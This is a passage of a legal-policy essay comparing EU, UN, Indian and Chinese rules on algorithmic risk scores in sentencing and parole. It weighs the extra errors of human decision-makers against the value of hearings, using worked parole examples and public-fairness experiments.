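### When the score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

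A prison sentence has such effects, but the GDPR doesn't cover public authorities when they prosecute crimes or carry out criminal penalties. The Law Enforcement Directive does. Its Article 11 requires each member state to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state can make exceptions by law, but that law must include safeguards, with "at least the right to obtain human intervention". Article 11 therefore doesn't guarantee that a human will decide every case, because a member state could let software decide first and give the prisoner a right to have a person step in.

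The most important ruling on these words is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerns a loan. A German bank turned down an applicant, OQ, after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling. The court noted that an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. It was worried about a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it if only the bank had made a decision.

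Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that having human staff at the bank made no difference, since they followed the scores in almost every case. The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, it applies even if nobody invokes it.

The CJEU was interpreting the GDPR, and its ruling refers to contracts. Article 11 of the directive uses nearly the same words about automated processing, so a court would probably reason similarly about a risk score. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle that question, or how strongly an official must draw on a score before the score itself counts as an automated decision. Frequent agreement with a score is poor evidence of strong reliance by itself, as the Wisconsin bail trial showed, but the bank's near-automatic refusals were much stronger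 evidence.

European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on the GDPR that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. EU law bars these authorities from supervising courts in their judicial work, so a defendant would have to enforce a similar rule against a judge by appealing.

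### Bans and oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that assesses the risk of someone committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act's preamble lists nationality, home address, debts and type of car among the things a forecast must not be based on.

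This ban probably doesn't cover most of the tools that courts and parole boards use, because they also count actual convictions. The Act classes tools that predict reoffending "not solely on the basis of the profiling" of people as high-risk, so the legislators evidently expected some of them to remain lawful. The boundary is unclear, since any automated forecast from a prisoner's file is a kind of profiling. A points sheet that a probation officer fills in by hand may not count as AI.

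High-risk systems also include those that help judges research facts and law and apply the law to the facts, which would cover a program that recommends sentences. The preamble says the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble only guides interpretation, and the binding articles are about oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. The body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties ensure that overseers can override the system, but don't require them to consider whether they should.

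The oversight duties aren't in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to uses such as criminal justice from 2 December 2027.

### The United Nations, India and China

The strongest international statement of a right to a human judge is *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the UN General Assembly by Margaret Satterthwaite, the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. She interprets the right to an independent and impartial tribunal as requiring access to a human judge. The treaty behind that right, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), doesn't specify that judges must be human. A rapporteur is an independent expert,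 so her interpretation can influence courts but doesn't bind them.

She gives little argument for it beyond what judges told her. Some thought that only a human verdict could guarantee a defendant's dignity, and others that AI can't reason and so can't give reasons. She also quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which wrote in 2025 that legitimacy comes from the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". This claim is about perceived legitimacy, so unlike the point about dignity, it would lose its force if people came to trust machines.

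Satterthwaite is more persuasive when she writes that keeping a human in the loop will often fail to ensure that the judge has decided independently. A judge can't look inside an algorithm to see whether flawed data shaped its output, and if the judge repeats the work by hand, the court loses the time it hoped to save. Her recommendation on forecasts is also broader than any rule against decisions based "solely" on an algorithm. She says predictive analytics "should never be used as a basis for prosecution or detention". On its natural reading, this would stop a court or parole board from citing a high score as even one reason among several for keeping someone in prison, though it might still allow a low score to support release.

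The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) go almost as far. The court's AI committee asked for comments in June, and Chief Justice Surya Kant still called the regulations a draft on 1 October, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026).

The draft would ban AI risk scoring "for any purpose in Court processes", including bail decisions and predictions of reoffending, and no authority could relax the ban. Yet it would let a program recommend a sentence, provided the judge gives the advice "independent judicial evaluation". An Indian judge could therefore see a program's proposal of six years but not its estimate that the defendant has a 40 per cent chance of reoffending. The proposal might still reflect a prediction of reoffending, because if judges in the past gave longer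 terms to men who seemed dangerous, a program trained on their sentences would do the same. Another clause forbids using AI to "predict, profile, or infer" a defendant's future conduct, but a court would struggle to find out whether a program had done so in recommending a sentence.

Under the draft, an official who makes a plainly wrong decision with a system's help could not use the system's opacity or an invented fact as an excuse. The rule on checking is looser, since an official could skip verification by recording a reason. That exception should not apply to sentencing, where the duty of independent evaluation is absolute, but the draft does not say so explicitly. Forbes India's *India's AI court regulations put judicial accountability first* defends the draft by arguing that public acceptance of an institution's use of a new tool depends more on legitimacy than on accuracy. Legitimacy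 here means perceived legitimacy, as it did for the Pakistani court.

In China, a firm statement of principle may achieve little. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions that bar AI from replacing judges, however far the technology advances. AI's results are for reference only, and the judge bears responsibility for the decision. But the same opinions encourage software that warns when a ruling deviates from earlier ones. Courts in Jiangsu province had already used a system that predicts a sentence from similar cases and alerts supervisors when a judge's draft sentence differs too much from the prediction.

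Satterthwaite, drawing on research by Rachel Stern and colleagues, reports that AI tools in Chinese courts monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges an incentive to conform. Such a judge is the right official to decide and is free to depart from the recommendation, but doing so may harm her career. A rule requiring a human decision needs to protect her from that harm, or she may follow the program for reasons unrelated to the case.

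### Three cases

The wording of each rule matters most when a human is present but may not be deciding. The table applies each rule to three such cases, as if it governed all of them. In the first, a statute bars a prisoner from a parole hearing because of his risk score, as Louisiana's law barred Calvin Alexander. In the second, Isaac Taylor's Judge Joe could depart from the program's recommended sentence but never does. In the third, a judge sentences a burglar to six years and cites the burglary, his record and a high risk score.

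| Rule | Score bars a hearing by statute | Judge always follows the program | Judge cites the score among other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, as first passed | Forbidden, unless the statute makes an exception | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Virginia, as enacted | Probably allowed if an official applies the bar | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Forbidden without a right to human intervention | Probably forbidden | Usually allowed |
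| AI Act's oversight duties | Probably breached | Met, if he is competent and free to override | Met, on the same terms |
| Satterthwaite's recommendations | Forbidden | Contrary to their purpose | Forbidden, if the score helps to justify prison |
| India's draft | Forbidden in a court, but probably doesn't cover parole | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Alexander's case is the hardest for an ordinary statute to fix, because another statute created the problem. Virginia's legislature could copy Louisiana's rule by writing an exception to its own law. Only a higher law, such as a constitution or EU law, could prevent that. Under Article 11, a European government could defend the bar on parole by saying that its parliament had authorised it, but it would also have to let Alexander ask for human intervention. That would help him only if an official could consider his near-blindness and had the power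 to lift the bar. The AI Act's duties also support giving an official that power, since nobody can oversee the use of a score if the law forbids everyone to disregard it.

India's draft wouldn't help Alexander, because it covers courts and tribunals, while prison authorities and state governments generally decide parole there. Most of these rules also wouldn't apply if Louisiana had simply barred everyone with an earlier parole violation, because no machine would have made a prediction about him. He still couldn't have put his case to the board, so a rule against automated decisions doesn't guarantee a hearing.

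The "solely" rules and India's duty of independent evaluation forbid what Judge Joe does, but a breach is hard to prove because he can write the same reasons as a judge who thought the case through. The record of a thousand cases might expose him where a single judgment wouldn't, much as the pattern of refusals did in the SCHUFA case, but few defendants could get that record. Joe could also hide the pattern by rejecting one recommendation in twenty at random. Hayes's first draft would have made his conduct harder to hide by requiring him to write down why he accepted each recommendation, though he could have had a language model write the reasons.

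The third judge complies with any rule that only forbids relying solely on the tool, even if she would have given five years without the score. Wisconsin's rule against determinative scores is stricter as written, but a court applying it also has to know why she chose her sentence. The outright bans avoid that question, because a court need only check whether she had the score. Even under a ban, she may think the burglar dangerous and add a year for that reason, relying on her own untested estimate, which is probably less accurate than the score.

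## Weighing a human decision against its extra errors

A law that hides an algorithm's score from a judge, or lets her overrule it, will often lead to mistakes that a good algorithm would have avoided. Opponents of requiring a human decision think the benefits to the state are too small to justify those mistakes.

### Huq's four grounds

Huq asks what could justify a general right to a human decision, in welfare offices as well as courts, and considers four possible grounds.

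The most obvious ground for choosing between a human and a machine is accuracy. American courts promise a procedure that keeps mistakes to an acceptable level across many cases, not a correct result for each person. Huq thinks a machine that can do the job at all will often make fewer mistakes than people do, so accuracy tends to favour the machine.

The right might also rest on the interests of the person being judged. Huq doubts that taking part is valuable enough in itself to justify the right, so he considers what the person can tell the decision-maker. He gives the example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had confused her record. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. A right to human review seems well suited to cases like hers.

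He replies that reviewers would also hear appeals from people the machine had judged correctly, and some of them would win. Whether someone appealed might also depend more on wealth or education than on the merits of the case. He cites studies in which probation officers adjusted a tool's risk ratings and made them less accurate. And if a tool ignores something important, correcting one person's result leaves everyone else subject to the same flawed tool, so he would rather spend the money on audits and better data.

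A third possible ground is that the state owes people reasons and individual treatment, whatever the result. Huq answers that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that the people who design an algorithm build their reasons into it beforehand. He also thinks a prediction can properly be based on evidence about groups.

The last argument for human decisions is their effect on society. Human decision-makers slow the state down, guard against blind trust in machines and let the law adapt to new cases. Huq sees some value in this, but he thinks a right to a human decision is an unreliable way to protect everyone, because it works only when individuals invoke it.

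He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". For him, a well-calibrated tool must do more than produce scores that match outcomes. It must also avoid flawed data, meet ordinary industry standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He calls the idea tentative and leaves most of the details for later.

Calvin Alexander could have used such a right to complain that Louisiana's risk tool ignores his blindness. If he had won, other disabled prisoners would have benefited too. But if the court had found the tool good enough, he would have stayed in prison without anyone considering his case.

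Huq shows that none of these grounds covers every decision the state makes, but he leaves open whether any of them covers prison. Several of his examples, such as speed limits and seat belts, have little to do with prison, and he thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with a moral component. Someone could accept nearly all of his argument and still require a person to pass sentence.

### Sunstein and the cost of noise

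Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, is more worried about inconsistency. In *Noise* (2021), written with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, and in a 2022 article on governing by algorithm, he draws attention to unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. A formula avoids this variation because it always gives the same answer for the same file.

The book uses a standard equation:

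average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the distance between the average judgement and the right one, and noise is the spread of judgements around their average. Suppose the right sentence for a robbery is four years, and judges give five on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Their average squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. A program that always gave five years would have a squared error of 1, and a harsher one that always gave five and a half would have a squared error of 2.25.

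Nobody knows the right sentence, but whatever it is, replacing the judges' differing sentences with their average reduces the squared error by 4. The state can therefore know that it has reduced the error without knowing how much remains.

Huq's example is the Supreme Court's 2005 decision to make the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges back much of their discretion. He cites a study by Crystal Yang, who found that sentencing differences between judges then doubled, so a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge might serve six months longer. Some studies found that racial gaps widened too.

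But some variation isn't noise. If one judge learns that a man broke someone's jaw to punish a witness, and another judge misses it, neither should give the average of their two sentences. Courts can also reduce noise without an algorithm. If three judges each chose a sentence independently and the court imposed the average, the noise term in the example would fall from 4 to about 1.3, though the court would need three times as many judges. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein mostly recommend improvements of this kind. Their argument is strong against a lone judge with wide discretion, but much weaker against human decisions in general.

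### Actual courts and actual machines

*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* reports Vincent Chiao's proposal to compare sentencing software with existing courts. This comparison makes requiring a human decision look worse, because the extra mistakes happen whether or not officials listen, but the prisoner benefits only if they do. Parole applicants in Texas can't attend a hearing, so replacing the board with a tool would not deprive them of one. Suppose another state's board holds 1,000 hearings but really listens to the prisoner in only 200. The state then accepts the extra mistakes from all 1,000 decisions in return for 200 real hearings.

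Defenders of human judgement can say that the state should improve the other 800. That is the right answer if the state is willing to pay for it. If it isn't, they are defending a better board than the one that actually makes the decisions.

Chiao's test should also apply to the algorithms. In Louisiana, the realistic alternative to a human board is TIGER, which the legislature has already used to restrict parole, rather than a published and independently tested formula. It is also uncertain how much less accurate people are than tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed results in comparisons of the two, and in Dane County the judges did better than the tool.

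### Thirty more mistakes of each kind

In the earlier example of 1,000 prisoners, 300 would reoffend if released, and the tool and the parole board each keep 400 in prison. The tool is about as good as real ones. Its AUC is 0.69, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an analysis of 68 studies that found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general and 0.72 for violence.

If the board decides, 30 more harmless prisoners stay in prison, and 30 more of those released go on to commit crimes. The seriousness of those crimes matters a great deal. If violence made up the same share of reoffending as in the Broward County records, about seven of the 30 would commit a violent crime.

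Prisoners as a group don't lose any freedom if the board decides instead of the tool, because 400 stay in prison either way. A man who has no idea whether he will reoffend has a 40 per cent chance of staying in prison under both systems. A man who won't reoffend does slightly worse with the board, which holds 33 per cent of such prisoners, compared with 29 per cent for the tool. A man who will reoffend does better with the board, which holds 57 per cent of such prisoners, compared with 67 per cent for the tool.

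The extra mistakes in human decisions hurt harmless prisoners and future victims. The prisoners at least get a hearing in return, but the victims get nothing, and nobody can ask for their consent because nobody knows who they will be.

Criminal trials also lead to new victims, since some guilty people go free and offend again. Most people accept this because strict rules of proof keep innocent people out of prison. The board in the example can't use that defence, because it makes more mistakes of both kinds than the algorithm and offers only a human decision in return.

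### A gap of 5 and a gap of 150

The added harm of leaving a parole decision to humans depends on how many more mistakes of each kind the board makes than the tool. Suppose refusing parole keeps someone in prison for two more years.

| Gap per 1,000 prisoners | Average needless imprisonment added per hearing | Hearings for each extra reoffender released |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 days | 200 |
| 30 | 22 days | 33 |
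| 150 | 110 days | 7 |

If human judges make 5 more errors than the algorithm, anyone who thinks prisoners are owed a hearing should be willing to accept those errors. Even in a careful study, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

With a gap of 30, the choice depends largely on the quality of the hearings. If a board spends two minutes on each prisoner, the hearings hardly justify 30 needless detentions and 30 more reoffenders. If it listens carefully and sometimes changes its mind, the extra errors may be acceptable, particularly if most of the extra crimes are minor. The state can also try to reduce the gap while keeping hearings, for example by showing the board the score and checking whether its overrides reduce errors.

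Human decisions would be very hard to defend if, out of every 1,000 prisoners, they kept 150 more harmless people in prison and released 150 more reoffenders than the algorithm would. Huq quotes Judge Henry Friendly's view that every extra safeguard uses up resources, and that at some point this outweighs the benefit to the people it protects. Anyone who thinks the right to a human decision is absolute has to accept even this many extra errors.

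No existing tool is likely to create that choice. A board that picked 400 people at random would catch about 120 of the 300 reoffenders, only 80 fewer than the tool in the example. For the gap to reach 150, the board would have to do worse than chance, or the tool would have to catch at least 270 of the 300. Tools might become that good, but for now the trade-off is between a modest gain in accuracy and the value of the hearing.

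### Can the prisoner give up the hearing?

If the hearing is for the prisoner's benefit, perhaps he should be able to waive it, as American defendants waive their right to a trial when they plead guilty. The 30 harmless people who stay in prison only because of the board's extra mistakes would gladly have waived their hearings if they had known this would happen. Their choice would not hurt future victims, because the more accurate algorithm would assess these prisoners instead.

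However, while being heard and getting reasons are mostly for the prisoner, condemnation is also for the victim and the public. The woman Brock Turner assaulted had an interest in whether somebody judged the seriousness of what he did, and Turner couldn't waive that interest for her. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *Singer v. United States* (1965) that a defendant has no constitutional right to waive a jury and be tried by a judge alone if the prosecutor or the court objects. Letting a prisoner waive a human decision therefore makes more sense when a parole board is considering only risk than when a judge is choosing a sentence.

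A prisoner's choice between the tool and a hearing also has to be free. If the tool gives a result immediately and the board has a nine-month waiting list, he may choose the tool even though he would have preferred a hearing. A state could nearly abolish hearings by underfunding the board, while telling prisoners they still had a right to one.

### How fair people think machine judges are

A human hearing could prevent some crime if people obey the law more when they feel that officials have treated them fairly. Huq describes research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler that links being heard by an official to later compliance with the law, but notes that other researchers have challenged it. The effect wouldn't have to be large to offset the board's extra errors. In the example, the board releases 600 people, of whom 130 reoffend. If hearings lowered the reoffending rate among them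 by five percentage points, there would be 30 fewer reoffenders, which would cancel out the 30 extra ones. Nobody appears to have shown that parole hearings have this effect.

The evidence on what people think is better. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports a September 2020 experiment with 1,710 people, a sample that matched the US population in age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read a story in which a man sought a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and lost. The stories differed in whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, whether there was a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow the method used. All of them described the decision-maker as highly competent.

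On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure's fairness 0.47 points lower on average when the algorithm decided than when the person did. Judging by the published standard error, that is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 and an understandable method by 0.31. If those effects add up, an algorithm with both would be rated at least as fair as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that the public may not think human judges have a fairness advantage that machines could never match.

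The gap between human and algorithmic decisions was 0.56 for a choice between five and fifteen years in prison and 0.35 for a refund that depended on inspecting a camera for smudges, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. A hearing added 0.47 when a person decided and 0.13 when an algorithm did. This difference was more suggestive, though not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and is what one would expect if people think a real hearing needs a human listener.

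In a later study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added a judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, this arrangement eliminated the overall fairness gap, even when the judge hardly scrutinised the recommendation. It eliminated the gap for white and conservative participants but only narrowed it for black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where token human oversight makes a bad algorithm seem legitimate. ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, summarised an earlier draft for a seminar. In that draft, black participants saw a smaller gap between robot and human courts than white participants did.

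Other experiments had similar results. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 participants thought AI judges were less fair than human judges, but saw little difference between human judges and a combination of human and AI. In *Fair governance with humans and machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), participants rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest, above people deciding alone, and fully automated decisions as the least fair.

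### Why public opinion doesn't settle the question

Public approval is not enough to make a decision legitimate. The 2026 experiments suggest that most people would be satisfied if the state paid someone to glance at each of the algorithm's recommendations and sign it. But the prisoner would still not have had a hearing, and nobody would have thought about whether he should be in prison.

The participants were also judging a story about someone else. Prisoners are a small and unpopular minority, and most people will never face a parole board, so a majority could be happy with a procedure that wrongs prisoners.

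Giving the public what it prefers can also do harm. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective algorithm for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions under pressure from residents, who had good reason to distrust the officials responsible for lead in their drinking water. But the human decisions found defective pipes at a much lower rate than the algorithm had.

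People may also get used to machine judges. The participants in the 2020 experiment had never used ChatGPT. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system, after years of letting players use similar technology to challenge calls. Attitudes to sentencing may change more slowly, because there is no equivalent of a replay to show whether a sentence was right. A scandal might even make people more hostile to machines. Either way, a right based only on current preferences would disappear if people stopped caring about it.

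### Four ways to divide the work

The state doesn't have to choose between a human board and a machine for every case. How many errors a mixture produces depends on how often the two would disagree. Suppose the tool and the board would treat the 1,000 prisoners like this:

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Both would hold | 130 | 90 |
| Only the tool would hold | 70 | 110 |
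| Only the board would hold | 40 | 140 |
| Neither would hold | 60 | 360 |

The arrangements then have these results, provided the board judges each prisoner as it would have done without the tool:

| Arrangement | Held | Held needlessly | Released and reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board decides every case | 400 | 230 | 130 |
| Tool decides every case | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Tool decides, and half of those it refuses appeal to the board | 310 | 145 | 135 |
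| Tool may release, and the board decides the rest | 220 | 90 | 170 |
| Prisoner chooses after seeing the tool's answer | 220 | 90 | 170 |

**A human always decides.** Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN rapporteur, takes this position on trials, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend it for judging in general. This arrangement can meet every condition of legitimacy, since the same person can hear the prisoner, give reasons, consider him as an individual, condemn him where the decision calls for it and answer for the result. But it holds more people needlessly than any of the other arrangements.

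**A machine decides and a human hears appeals.** Lord Sales suggested this for planning, welfare and regulatory cases, but not for serious crime. A prisoner who appeals can get a hearing and individual attention, as long as the board considers his case afresh. He also needs the machine's reasons, or he won't know what to argue against. If he doesn't appeal, no human has considered his case, which in a sentencing case means that nobody has condemned him.

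Huq rejects even a narrower version, in which only people just above the tool's cut-off could appeal, because the reviewers would also reverse some correct decisions. In the example, the board releases 90 people on appeal, of whom 55 are harmless and 35 reoffend. He is right that supporters of appeals tend to forget the 35. But someone who thinks needless imprisonment is at least as bad as a typical new offence could reasonably accept releasing the 35 in order to free the 55.

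**A machine may grant release but never refuse it.** Under this arrangement, nobody stays in prison without a chance to persuade a person, and a named official answers for every refusal. The board also has 400 cases instead of 1,000, so the same staff can spend two and a half times as long on each. Two existing rules partly resemble this arrangement. Hawaii's parole board must normally release low-risk applicants, and Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive is aimed mainly at automated decisions that harm people.

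Compared with a board that decides every case, this arrangement needlessly holds 140 fewer people but releases 40 more who reoffend. The state could reduce the number who reoffend by sending more borderline cases to the board. A crime victim might also object that the tool released the offender before anyone listened to her. And the board might treat every case it received as dangerous because the tool had not released the prisoner. If it refused release in all 400 cases, the hearings would change no outcomes and the errors would be exactly those of the tool.

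The equivalent at sentencing would be a program that could order probation but not prison. If it gave probation for a serious assault, the offender would have little reason to complain, but the victim could say that no person had condemned the crime.

**The defendant could choose** between a human decision and an algorithmic one. Huq describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a broad right to opt out of automated decisions, although the EU's top court has since read it as a prohibition. He doesn't propose giving prisoners a choice, but he notes that some people find a machine less humiliating, which supports the idea. Defendants who want a person to hear them, give them reasons and answer for the decision could choose a human. Condemnation remains a problem, because the defendant isn't entitled to waive it.

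The errors depend on what prisoners know when they choose between the tool and the board. If they have seen the tool's decision, the 600 it would release will choose the tool and the other 400 will choose the board. This has the same effect as letting the tool grant release but not refuse it. If they have to choose without seeing the decision, the tool offers a better chance of release than the board only to those who expect to stay out of trouble. Board members might work this out and start to treat a request for a hearing as a sign that the prisoner is dangerous.
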